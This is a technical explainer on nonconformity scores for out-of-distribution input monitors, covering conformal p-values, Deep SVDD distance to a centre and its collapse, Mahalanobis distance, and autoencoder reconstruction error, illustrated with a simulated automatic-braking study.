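# Distance to a centre and reconstruction error as nonconformity scores for monitoring neural network inputs

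## What an input monitor does and what a nonconformity score is

Developers judge a neural network by its error on examples held out of training. This test error predicts later performance only while new inputs resemble those used in training and testing. An input drawn from the same distribution as the training data is in-distribution, and one drawn from a different distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD). The network's error can be far larger on an OOD input than in testing, because training did not constrain its output for such inputs. The larger error is usually not apparent from the output. For example, a network that estimates distances from pictures returns a figure in metres even when the picture is unreadable.

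An input monitor is a separate program that runs beside the network and checks each input as it arrives, without changing the network's output. It computes a number that measures how much the input differs from the training data. If that number is too high, the monitor raises an alarm, and the larger system can then switch to another controller or call in a person. Testing before deployment cannot replace the monitor, because every training set leaves out some conditions that the system will later meet.

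Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, simulated a car that must brake automatically behind a stationary one. The car starts about 100 m away at 90 to 100 km/h. A camera delivers a frame every 50 ms, and a network estimates the distance to the stationary car from each frame. A controller uses that distance and the car's speed to set the brakes, to stop the car one to three metres short. The simulator, an open-source program called CARLA, has a rain setting from 0 to 100. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the distance network on 8,160 images with the rain set at random between 0 and 20, and its average error in testing was 0.56 m. In one run where the rain rose above 20, the error grew to almost 9 m and the car hit the stationary one. Rain in this simulation changes only the camera images, not the car's physics,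 so slippery roads did not contribute to the crash.

The experimenters chose the threshold of 20 themselves. At a setting of 21, the frame counts as OOD even though the picture has hardly changed and the distance estimate is still good. The network also makes some errors on ordinary frames. A monitor of this kind therefore measures how unusual an input is, not whether the network is wrong about it. The monitor is still useful because unusual inputs and errors often occur together, but an alarm is a reason for caution, not proof of a mistake.

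### Scores, held-out data and p-values

A nonconformity measure is a function that assigns each input a number, called its nonconformity score, which is higher the less the input resembles the training data. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) gives a simple example, the average distance from the input to its *k* nearest training examples.

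Whether a score of 2.4 is high depends on the units, the data and the measure, so the monitor needs reference scores to compare it with. Producing them takes two separate datasets. The proper training set is used to fit the scoring model. The calibration set is held-out in-distribution data that the model scores to provide the reference. The two must not overlap, because a model tends to give misleadingly low scores to the examples it was fitted to. In the braking experiment, the 8,160 images used to train the distance network also served as the proper training set, and Cai and Koutsoukos collected another 2,040 images under the same random settings for calibration.

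The comparison itself is a matter of counting. The conformal p-value is the share of calibration scores at least as high as the new score, with the new input counted in. For $n$ calibration scores $\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_n$ and a new score $\alpha$,

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha\}}{n + 1}.$$

Suppose the nine calibration scores are 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.7, 2.0, 2.2, 2.6 and 3.5, and a new frame scores 2.4. Two of the calibration scores are at least that high. Counting the new frame itself makes three out of ten, so the p-value is 0.3, which is not unusual. If the frame had scored 4.0, no calibration score would have been as high, and the p-value would have been 1/10.

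The monitor raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a threshold, usually written ε, that the operator sets in advance. With only nine calibration scores, the p-value is always at least 0.1, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.05 would never raise an alarm. With 2,040 scores, the minimum is 1/2,041, or about 0.0005. The p-value depends only on the score's rank, so a frame that scored 400 would get the same 0.1 as the frame that scored 4.0. Cai and Koutsoukos leave the new input out of the count and divide by the number of calibration scores alone. With 2,040 scores this makes little difference, except that the smallest possible p-value becomes zero.

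A score's rank is informative here only if the data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not change when they are reordered. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, though exchangeability is a somewhat weaker condition than independence. If the nine calibration inputs and the new one are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so it has a one in ten chance of being the highest. False alarm control depends on this fact, which holds for any fixed nonconformity measure, even a bad one. Exchangeability is harder to justify for video, because a frame taken 50 ms after the last one looks almost the same. Cai and Koutsoukos shuffle their recorded images before splitting them, but a monitor cannot shuffle the frames that arrive while the car is driving.

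A low p-value has several possible causes, and the p-value alone is not enough to distinguish them. The input may be OOD, or it may be a rare but legitimate in-distribution input of the kind that occasionally appears in any large sample. The data may also have violated the assumption behind the p-value, which would make the p-value itself unreliable.

### From conformal prediction to anomaly detection

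The method grew out of work on how far one can trust a classifier's individual predictions. In *Learning by Transduction*, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998) studied this for the support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary between two classes depends on a small number of training examples, the support vectors. They added the new point to the training data under each label in turn and refitted the machine each time. If the new point was one of only a few support vectors, that label made the data look improbable. They expressed the improbability as the payout on a lottery ticket, and p-values were introduced only later. They also derived a measure that is useful for monitoring, which they called the "possibility" of the data. Low possibility meant that the data looked improbable under both labels, which pointed to a problem with the input itself, and predictions on such data were typically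 very poor.

A year later, Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk (1999), in *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility*, put the idea into the form still in use. They gave each example a "strangeness" value, taken from the weight that the fitted machine placed on it, and turned the rank of the new example into a p-value with the same count as above. They called the p-value of the predicted label its credibility. In one test, they trained on 500 handwritten digits to tell eights from all other digits, then classified 100 more and got three wrong. Those three predictions had a confidence of 95 to 99%, which reflects how firmly the method rejected the other label, but a credibility of only 0.8 to 4.6%. A threshold on credibility would therefore have caught all three errors. However, the paper gives no credibility values for the 97 digits classified correctly, so we can't tell how many correct predictions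 the same threshold would have rejected.

Laxhammar and Falkman used the ranking without labels to monitor ships. An odd route may point to smuggling or an imminent collision, and nobody has a list of all the odd routes in advance. After *Conformal prediction for distribution-independent anomaly detection in streaming vessel data* (2010), they described a nearest-neighbour detector for whole paths in *Sequential Conformal Anomaly Detection in trajectories based on Hausdorff distance* (2011). The general procedure, conformal anomaly detection, pools the new example with all the earlier ones and scores every example against the rest of the pool. It then converts the rank of the new example's score to a p-value and raises an alarm if the p-value is below ε.

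Apart from ε, the operator chooses only the nonconformity measure. In *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories* (2012), Laxhammar and Falkman wrote that this measure "determines the character of the detectable anomalies". In their example, ships in a harbour follow each other closely, while ships in open water spread out. A track that is clearly wrong for the harbour can therefore lie nearer to its neighbours than a normal open-water track does to its own, and a plain nearest-neighbour distance ranks it as unremarkable. Calibration cannot correct this, because the p-value preserves the measure's ranking. They instead used a measure that compares the density around a track with the density around its neighbours.

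The original procedure takes a lot of computation because every new example changes the pool, so the detector has to score the whole pool again. *Conformalized density- and distance-based anomaly detection in time-series data* (2016) names this as one of the main drawbacks. If the measure were a neural network, scoring each example against the others would mean retraining the network once per example, for every new input. Laxhammar and Falkman (2015), in *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories*, removed the repetition by fixing the split into a proper training set and a calibration set. The detector computes the calibration scores once, in advance, and then needs only one score and one look-up in a sorted list for each new input. However, it can no longer use the calibration data to fit the scoring model. Laxhammar and Falkman tried the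 method on recorded ship tracks and found that the share of tracks that set off an alarm matched the threshold. The tracks had no labels, so the experiment could not show how many dangerous ships the detector would catch.

Monitors for neural networks use this inductive form. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, restates it in essentially the same terms, with the same bound on false alarms and the same warning that the results depend on the nonconformity measure.

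### Why camera images called for learned scores

The early measures were simple. *iDECODe* (2022) lists nearest neighbours, ridge regression, support vector machines and random forests among those that came before neural networks. For anomaly detection the usual choice was a nearest-neighbour score without labels. *Exact Optimization of Conformal Predictors via Incremental and Decremental Learning* (2021) gives it as the sum of the distances from the new example to its *k* closest examples,

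$$A(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \delta^j(x),$$

where $\delta^j(x)$ is the $j$-th smallest distance. The alternative was a density estimate, which places a small bump of probability on every training example, adds the bumps up, and treats an input as strange where the total is low. Smith, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2014), in *Anomaly Detection of Trajectories with Kernel Density Estimation by Conformal Prediction*, used one on ship tracks and compared it with nearest neighbours. They first compressed the tracks to fewer dimensions.

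A ship's track is a short list of positions, but a camera frame in the braking experiment contains 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels in three colours). A nearest-neighbour score must store all 8,160 training images, about 1.2 billion numbers, and compare each new frame with every one of them. Density estimates are difficult because, in a space with that many dimensions, even thousands of images lie too far apart to show where the data are dense.

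Cai and Koutsoukos timed the nearest-neighbour score with *k* = 10 and plain Euclidean distance between images. The median was 2,098 ms a frame, while frames arrived every 50 ms. By the time the monitor had scored one frame, about forty more would have arrived, and a car at 97 km/h would have covered more than half of the 100 m it had to stop in. This does not rule out nearest neighbours, because most of that time is spent comparing whole images pixel by pixel. The same search over a few hundred well-chosen features per image would be much faster, but finding those features is already a learning problem.

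Cai and Koutsoukos instead moved the work to training time by training a second neural network on the proper training set. They computed the score from this network, whose weights replace the stored images. The distance score uses Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), a network trained to map normal inputs close to a fixed centre. The score is the squared distance between that centre and the network's output for the new input. The reconstruction score uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds the input from it. The score is the squared difference between the input and the rebuilt copy.

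Both scores are far faster to compute than the search through stored images. The Deep SVDD detector took about 2.4 ms a frame, less than the 3.9 ms that the distance-estimating network needed. For the reconstruction score, Cai and Koutsoukos used a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a distribution over codes, so the monitor can sample several reconstructions of the same frame. This detector took about 15 ms a frame with five samples, 31 ms with ten and 65 ms with twenty. Cai and Koutsoukos describe all of these times as much shorter than the interval between frames, which is true of five samples and arguably of ten, but with twenty the detector takes longer than that interval.

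## Building a score from the distance to a centre

Deep SVDD builds on support vector data description, an older method that finds the smallest sphere enclosing most of the training data and treats anything outside it as unusual. The older method measures distances through a kernel, a fixed formula for the similarity of two inputs, and its computing time grows at least with the square of the number of training inputs. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) replaced the kernel with a neural network trained to make the sphere small.

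### Training the network

The recipe uses only the proper training set:

1. Train an autoencoder to rebuild the training inputs.
2. Throw away the decoder and keep the encoder, which turns an input $x$ into a short list of numbers $\phi(x;W)$, where $W$ stands for the weights.
3. Pass the training inputs through the encoder once and set the centre $c$ to the mean of the outputs. The centre stays there from now on.
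4. Train the encoder further, so that its outputs move towards $c$.
5. Score a new input by the squared distance between its output and $c$.

Step 4 minimises the loss

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert W^{\ell}\rVert_F^2 .$$

The first term is the mean squared distance to the centre over the $n$ training inputs. The second is weight decay, the sum of all squared weights in the $L$ layers times a small constant, which keeps the weights from growing. With the trained weights $W^*$, the nonconformity score is

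$$s(x)=\lVert \phi(x;W^*)-c\rVert^2 .$$

For small colour photographs, Ruff and colleagues used an encoder with 128 outputs. They trained the autoencoder for 350 passes over the data and then the encoder alone for another 250, with λ set to one millionth. Other positions for the centre gave similar results, but training was faster and more reliable when the centre was near the encoder's initial outputs. *Needle in a Haystack* (2026) uses the same method, with several restarts from random weights, to find rare malignant cells in microscope images.

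A tiny network shows what this training does. Suppose each input is a pair of independent numbers, where $x_1$ varies around 0 with a variance of 1 and $x_2$ always stays close to 1. The network is a single unit that computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and both weights start at 1. The mean output on the first pass is 1, so $c=1$. A nonzero $w_1$ spreads the outputs around the centre, so training drives $w_1$ to 0 and leaves $w_2$ at about 1. The score becomes roughly $(x_2-1)^2$, which depends only on the number that barely varies among the training inputs. The input (0, 3) now scores about 4, while (50, 1) scores about 0, although no training input had $x_1$ near 50.

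### The variant with a radius

Training data sometimes contain a few unusual inputs, and the loss above pulls those towards the centre along with the rest. Ruff and colleagues therefore also gave a soft-boundary version, which trains a radius $R$ together with the weights and penalises only the inputs outside it:

$$R^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\{0,\ \lVert \phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2-R^2\}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert W^{\ell}\rVert_F^2 .$$

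The constant ν, between 0 and 1, sets what share of the training inputs may stay outside the sphere. With 100 training inputs and ν = 0.05, the penalty is the total excess divided by 5. Raising $R^2$ by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts one fifth of it from the penalty for every input outside. The sum of the two terms therefore rises if three inputs are outside, so the radius shrinks, and falls if seven are outside, so the radius grows. The radius settles where about five are outside, and Ruff and colleagues proved in general that the share outside is at most ν. In their experiments, after every five passes through the training data, they held the weights fixed and solved for the radius alone.

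A monitor with a calibration set does not need $R$ as its threshold, because subtracting the same $R^2$ from every score leaves the ranks, and therefore the p-values, unchanged. The parameter ν does not limit false alarms on new inputs, because it describes the inputs used to train the network. In *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection*, Pinsolle, Rouzoumka and colleagues (2026) ignored the radius and set the threshold at a quantile of the distances for separate radar samples that contained no target. Cai and Koutsoukos trained their braking monitor with the simpler loss, which has no radius.

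### How the score can collapse

A network can minimise either loss without learning anything useful by mapping every input to $c$, which makes the distance term and every score zero. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse. A standard measure of a score's quality is the AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, with ties counted as half. After collapse every pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

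A freely learned centre makes collapse easy. A network without bias terms, whose activation functions map zero to zero, outputs zero for every input when all its weights are zero. If training also moves the centre to zero, the whole loss is zero, including weight decay. A fixed centre must lie away from zero for the same reason.

Bias terms allow collapse even with a well-placed fixed centre. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted inputs. With a bias, the small network above computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$, and training can set both weights to 0 and $b$ to 1, which makes the output 1 for every input. Weight decay favours this solution because its penalty is lowest when the weights are zero, although *Needle in a Haystack* describes it as a safeguard against trivial solutions.

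An activation function with a nonzero limit can produce a bias by itself. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose one of a unit's inputs is a brightness that always lies between 0.1 and 1. With a weight of 100, the sigmoid receives a number between 10 and 100, so its output is always above 0.9999. The next layer can use that near-constant as a bias. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has no upper limit, and its lower limit is harmless because a constant zero adds nothing to the next layer.

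The usual precautions are therefore to fix the centre away from zero, leave out every bias and use ReLU or a similar activation. The same rules apply to the encoder during the autoencoder stage, because its weights carry over. Batch normalisation, a layer that standardises the numbers passing through it, usually includes a learned shift, which acts as a bias.

### What the precautions cost and where they fail

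Without biases, a network of plain ReLU layers doubles its output when every pixel value doubles, so it cannot have a unit that responds only above a certain brightness. A completely black frame always maps to zero and scores $\lVert c\rVert^2$, whatever the training data looked like. Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, warned that such restrictions may lead to worse features, and Lee, Hwang and Kim (2025), in *MADCluster*, said the same of the fixed centre. In tests, however, leaving out the biases seems to do little harm. When Chong and colleagues put them back without any other safeguard, the AUROC on images with shuffled blocks changed by less than 0.02 in all four tests, which is within the variation between runs.

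The precautions exclude a network that is constant on every possible input, but any feature that hardly changes in the training data can still act as a bias, as $x_2$ does in the small example. In a car, this feature could be the bonnet at the bottom of every camera frame. The network can then use the bonnet to map every frame close to the centre, including frames of heavy rain. Chong and colleagues saw standard Deep SVDD collapse to a point at learning rates (training step sizes) of 0.01 and 0.1, even though it had no biases. Training was more stable at 0.001. They kept the best version of each network from before the collapse, but they chose it with a validation set that was half anomalies, and the developer of a monitor may have no anomalies.

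Calibration does not repair a collapsed score, and it can hide the collapse. If the collapse is complete, a new score ties with all the calibration scores, so every p-value is 1 and the monitor never raises an alarm. In practice the scores usually still differ slightly, and their ranks then reflect meaningless details. An OOD frame may then be about as likely to raise an alarm as an ordinary one, with a probability near the threshold ε. An operator who checks only the false alarm rate would miss the problem, because that rate would match ε as intended.

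Comparing calibration scores with the scores of deliberately damaged inputs, such as frames with shuffled blocks, is a better test for collapse than checking whether the calibration scores are small. If the two groups overlap almost completely, the network has probably collapsed, but if they separate, the score responds to at least that kind of damage. Small calibration scores don't prove collapse because training is supposed to make them small and their units are arbitrary.

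A milder form of the problem can appear when training goes on for too long. De Melo Costa, Rimmel and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Convergence Collapse in Fixed-Target Anomaly Detectors via Kernel-Anchored Locality Regularization*, studied detectors that train a network to match a fixed target and use the remaining error as the score. They proved that if a continuous network reaches zero loss, every point in the region covered by the training distribution gets the same score. For Deep SVDD, this result applies only to the region of normal data, so the effect elsewhere has to be measured. They trained Deep SVDD for 100 passes through the data on six tabular datasets and compared the best AUROC during training with the final one. The drop was 0.119 on one dataset and between 0.003 and 0.034 on the other five. The final value can never exceed the best, so some of the small drops may be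 noise, but the drop of 0.119 is harder to explain that way. For a related detector, held-out normal data scored almost the same as the training data throughout, so the usual check for overfitting would not reveal the decline.

### Changing the loss or the target

The earlier remedies add a loss term that a constant network cannot minimise. Chong and colleagues tried two variants, a penalty for outputs that vary too little within a batch and an extra layer trained to classify inputs by random labels. Both still collapsed at the high learning rates. *DASVDD* (2021) keeps the decoder and adds the reconstruction error to the loss, because the input cannot be reconstructed from a constant code. This makes it safe to learn the centre, but a poorly chosen weight between the two terms lets one of them dominate the loss.

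*MADCluster* also learns the centre. It adds a clustering loss that rewards outputs for pointing in the same direction as the centre. This rules out an output of zero, which has no direction, but not collapse to another point. If every output equals the same nonzero centre, the distances are all zero, the directions agree perfectly, and both losses are at their minimum. Any protection against this collapse would therefore have to come from the course of training.

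Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, have a stronger argument. A normalising flow is an invertible network that turns complicated data into a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. They consider flows that stretch or shrink volume by the same factor everywhere. That factor is $|\det J|$, where $J$ is the matrix of the network's partial derivatives. Fitting such a flow by maximum likelihood, with a suitably scaled Gaussian around $c$, amounts to minimising

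$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2-\ln|\det J| .$$

This loss keeps the Deep SVDD distance term but changes the second term. As the network squeezes the data towards a point, $|\det J|$ approaches zero and the loss goes to infinity. For example, if $x$ is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, $\phi(x)=ax$ with $a>0$, and $c=0$, then the distance term is $a^2$. On its own, this term keeps falling as $a$ goes to 0 and the data collapse. The new loss, $a^2-\ln a$, is smallest at $a\approx 0.71$.

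The same change addresses a second weakness, which is that the Deep SVDD loss does not require less likely inputs to lie farther from the centre. Abu Zaid and colleagues construct a function that reverses the order by mapping a point at distance $r$ from the mean of the data to a distance of $1/(\alpha r)$ from the centre. For Gaussian data in ten dimensions, a large enough $\alpha$ makes the distance loss as small as desired. Yet a point at distance 6, which is very rare, scores a quarter as much as a typical one at distance 3. They do not show that training finds this function, but on artificial data the Deep SVDD distance did not follow the true density, while the flow's distance did in up to 128 dimensions. The drawback is that an invertible network needs as many outputs as inputs, which is a lot for a camera frame, so the method is more practical on features that another network has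 compressed.

Other proposals need labels or a different target. In *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) train with a small number of labelled anomalies, which must lie outside a larger sphere around the same centre. Their loss rewards a wide gap between the two spheres, so a network that separates the groups gets a lower loss than a collapsed one. The developer must already have examples of what the monitor should catch.

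*Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) makes contraction to a single point the goal, and its network learns the movement that would carry each input there. This movement differs between inputs, so a constant output is no longer a solution, and the paper reports no collapse problem. De Melo Costa and colleagues later found that this detector also got worse with long training, by as much as 0.218 in AUROC on one dataset. They propose keeping the network's output close to a weighted average of the targets of nearby training points. As it stands, this does not help Deep SVDD, because every training point has the same target $c$, so the average is always $c$, which is what a collapsed network outputs.

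### Distance to the centre of the predicted class

A classifier's training data fall into groups, so a single centre can lie where there are no data. Suppose a fixed encoder places one class around (0, 0) and another, equally large, around (10, 0). The overall mean is (5, 0). An input that the encoder places there scores 0, while a typical member of either class scores 25.

Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure the distance to the centre of the predicted class instead. Their model contains a classifier and a VAE, and it trains the VAE's codes to cluster by class. For each class $y$, the centre $c_y$ is the mean code of the training inputs with that label. To score an input $x$, the model predicts a class $y'$, draws a code $z$ from the encoder and computes

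$$A_{\text{dist}}(x)=\lVert z-c_{y'}\rVert^2 .$$

This formula has $z$ where the printed one has $x$, because the text describes the distance from the input's representation, and an image can't be subtracted from a short code. In the example above, the input at (5, 0) now scores 25 with either prediction, while typical inputs score close to 0.

The score depends on the prediction as well as the input. If an input maps to (9, 0) and the classifier assigns it to the class centred at (0, 0), it scores 81, although its squared distance from the other centre is only 1. This is useful because a disagreement between the code and the prediction is a reason to distrust the prediction, and the distance to the nearest centre would not reflect that disagreement. The method does not work for regression, because a continuous output, such as the braking network's distance in metres, has no classes and so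 no class centres.

### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary squared distance treats a difference of one unit the same in every direction, even if the training data vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variance of each feature and how the features vary together. For a feature vector $z$ and the training mean $\mu$, its square is

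$$d_M^2(z)=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

Take two uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variances 9 and 1. Each squared difference is then divided by its own variance:

| Point | Squared distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 25 | 25/9 ≈ 2.8 |
| (0, 4) | 16 | 16/1 = 16 |

The point (5, 0) is stranger than (0, 4) by plain distance. But (5, 0) is less than two standard deviations from the centre in the first direction, while (0, 4) is four standard deviations away in the second, so Mahalanobis distance reverses the ranking. This can change which inputs set off an alarm.

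The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlation between features. If two features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a squared Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance is about 1.05 for (1, 1) and 20 for (1, −1), because the features normally rise and fall together, but in (1, −1) one is above its mean and the other is below.

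The covariance has to be estimated from the proper training set, and this takes a lot of data. With 128 features the matrix has 8,256 separate entries, and with fewer than 129 training inputs its estimate has no inverse. Very small variances are also a problem, because a feature with a variance of 0.00000001 adds 100 to the squared distance when it is only 0.001 from the centre. Deep SVDD trains a network to pull its outputs together, which can easily produce such features, so rescaling them may magnify noise. The usual fix is to add a small constant to each variance before inverting the matrix.

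### Choosing centres, features and scaling

One centre is the natural start when the data have no known groups, as in the braking experiment. Deep SVDD can sometimes pull separate groups together, but in doing so it may erase the features that distinguish an unusual input from both. With class labels, several centres are the better default. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection*, give each class its own centre $C_k$ and radius $R_k$ and use the score

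$$f(x)=\min_k\left(\lVert \phi(x)-C_k\rVert^2-R_k^2\right).$$

Here the radii affect the ranking because they differ between classes. Suppose an input has a squared distance of 4 from the centre of a compact class with $R^2=1$ and 8 from the centre of a spread-out class with $R^2=9$. It lies outside the first sphere and inside the second, so its score is $8-9=-1$, even though the first centre is nearer. The loss also keeps each class out of the other classes' spheres, but this alone does not prevent collapse. If the network maps all inputs to one point, all centres are at that point and every radius is zero, then every term in the loss except weight decay is zero.

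The features can come from a network trained for the monitor, a general-purpose image network or the monitored network itself. Frozen features are a sensible baseline because no weights change, so the features cannot collapse while the centre is being fitted. They may still have lost the information that matters. Chong and colleagues ran isolation forest, a detector that separates points by random splits, on photographs with shuffled blocks. The AUROC was 0.83 with a compressed version of the raw pixels but 0.31, worse than guessing, with features from a pre-trained image network. This was partly because the network's pooling layer averages or discards details of position.

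Training the features for the task can help a lot. In *Deep Convolutional Large-Margin $\ell_p$-SVDD for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2026), joint training raised balanced accuracy by 24 to 34 percentage points over frozen features on one set of photographs with very uneven class sizes. However, that method learns from some labelled anomalies, which provide a training signal for keeping useful features. A Deep SVDD monitor trained only on normal data lacks this signal, so its developer should compare it with the frozen baseline on damaged inputs before relying on it.

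The Mahalanobis distance is usually safer than plain squared distance for frozen features, because their units are arbitrary, provided there are enough data to estimate the covariance. If class labels are available, it can use the class centres and one covariance matrix pooled over all classes, which needs far less data than a separate matrix for each class. Plain squared distance suits Deep SVDD outputs, because the training loss has already set the scale of each direction.

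## Building a score from reconstruction error

A distance score depends only on where an input's code lies, while a reconstruction score depends on how well an autoencoder can rebuild the input from that code. With an encoder $f$ and a decoder $g$, the reconstruction of an input $x$ is $\hat{x}=g(f(x))$. Training adjusts both parts to make the squared error small on the proper training set, and the score of a new input is the same error, added up over all pixels:

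$$A(x)=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2=\sum_i (x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2 .$$

Unlike Deep SVDD, an autoencoder cannot minimise its loss by collapsing to a constant code.

The score works if a network trained only on familiar inputs rebuilds them more accurately than unfamiliar ones. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) illustrates this with a network that has 784 inputs, a code of 64 numbers and 784 outputs. After training on handwritten digits, the network rebuilt a set of digits and one picture of a shoe. The shoe's error was more than three times the next largest, though a shoe is easy to distinguish from digits. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which covers detectors for agents that learn by trial and error, includes the same score but warns that a powerful autoencoder can sometimes rebuild out-of-distribution inputs accurately.

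Suppose the training images have four pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. The first two pixels are always nearly equal, and so are the last two. An autoencoder with a code of two numbers can store the mean of each pair, and its decoder can output each mean twice.

| Input | Code | Reconstruction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.02 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.64 |

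The first image almost follows the pattern, so only two pixels are wrong, by 0.1 each. The second breaks the pattern, and the code cannot represent the difference within a pair, so all four pixels are wrong by 0.4. Some programs report the mean of the squared errors over pixels instead of the sum, which gives 0.005 and 0.16 here. The ranking stays the same as long as all inputs have the same size.

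### How large the code should be

With a code of four numbers, the network in the example could copy every image exactly, and both scores would be 0. With a code of one number, it might store only the overall brightness. The familiar image would then score 0.27 and the strange one 0.64, which is about twice as much instead of 32 times as much.

Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, measured this effect on two sets of chest X-rays and two sets of brain scans. They trained autoencoders on healthy images only and tested how well the error picked out images with disease. The AUROC depended heavily on the code size:

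| Numbers in the code | Chest (RSNA) | Chest (VinDr-CXR) | Brain (Brain Tumor) | Brain (BraTS2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

Both chest datasets gave the best results with a code of four numbers, while the brain scans needed 16 or 32. The proposed explanation is that the code should hold all the information in a healthy image and none about the disease. If the code is too large, the network can reconstruct the diseased area, and if it is too small, the network reconstructs healthy images poorly as well. The right size therefore depends on how much the familiar images vary.

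Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, questioned whether the code has to be small. They tried codes at least as large as the input, and skip connections, which pass information from the encoder straight to the decoder, bypassing the code. For a plain autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs and tested on pictures of house numbers, skip connections raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.816, while a larger code alone gave 0.692. When clothing was familiar and handwritten digits were OOD, skip connections lowered the AUROC from 0.986 to 0.912. These networks were large enough to copy any input but evidently did not learn to do so. The results do not contradict the medical ones, because the smallest code that Yong and Brintrup tried was a tenth of the input size, or about 307 numbers for a photograph.

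A developer without OOD examples needs another way to choose the code size. *Searching for New Physics with Deep Autoencoders* (2018) increases the size until the reconstruction error stops falling much. On its particle physics data, this gave a code of six numbers, and detection also levelled off at about six. But on the RSNA X-rays, the error kept falling until the code had about 512 numbers, although detection was best with four. Trying several sizes on deliberately damaged inputs is a useful second check.

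### The variational autoencoder and its loss

The encoder of a VAE outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $s_j$ for each number in the code. The network then draws the code at random as $z_j=\mu_j+s_j\varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the decoder rebuilds the input from $z$. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced this network with a loss of two terms:

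$$-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}\left[\ln p(x|z)\right]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z|x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\right).$$

The first term, the fit term, is small when the decoder gives the actual input a high probability $p(x|z)$, averaged over the codes the encoder might draw. If the decoder treats pixel errors as Gaussian with a variance of 1, the fit term is half the squared reconstruction error plus a constant.

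The second is the KL term. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the encoder's distribution $q(z|x)$ differs from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, the prior, which is usually a standard Gaussian. In that case it equals

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2+s_j^2-1-\ln s_j^2\right).$$

The KL term for a code number with $\mu=0$ and $s=1$ is zero, but if the encoder gives those values for every input, that number contains no information about the input. With $\mu=2$ and $s=0.1$, the code number locates the input precisely, and the term is about 3.8. The KL term therefore penalizes information in the code, and the network stores only what improves the fit by more than the penalty. Kingma and Welling proved that the whole loss is never less than $-\ln p(x)$, so training raises a lower bound on the probability the model gives to the training data.

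Cai and Koutsoukos use the squared error alone as the score and leave out the KL term. An input with an unusual code can therefore still score low if the decoder reconstructs it well.

The KL term does not reliably improve detection. In the medical experiments, a VAE and a plain autoencoder, each with 16 numbers in the code, differed by at most 0.02 in AUROC on each dataset. Yong and Brintrup trained a VAE with a small code on photographs and tested whether it could detect house numbers. Its AUROC was 0.398, against 0.686 for the plain autoencoder, so it usually ranked the house numbers as more familiar than the photographs. With skip connections, the VAE reached 0.822.

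### The weight between the two terms

The decoder variance of 1 is an arbitrary choice. If pixels range from 0 to 1, a typical squared error per pixel is far smaller than 1, and the KL term can easily outweigh the fit. Developers often correct this by hand with a weight β:

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}} .$$

A large β heavily penalises information in the latent code, so reconstructions lose detail and even familiar inputs get larger errors. As β approaches zero, the VAE behaves more like a plain autoencoder.

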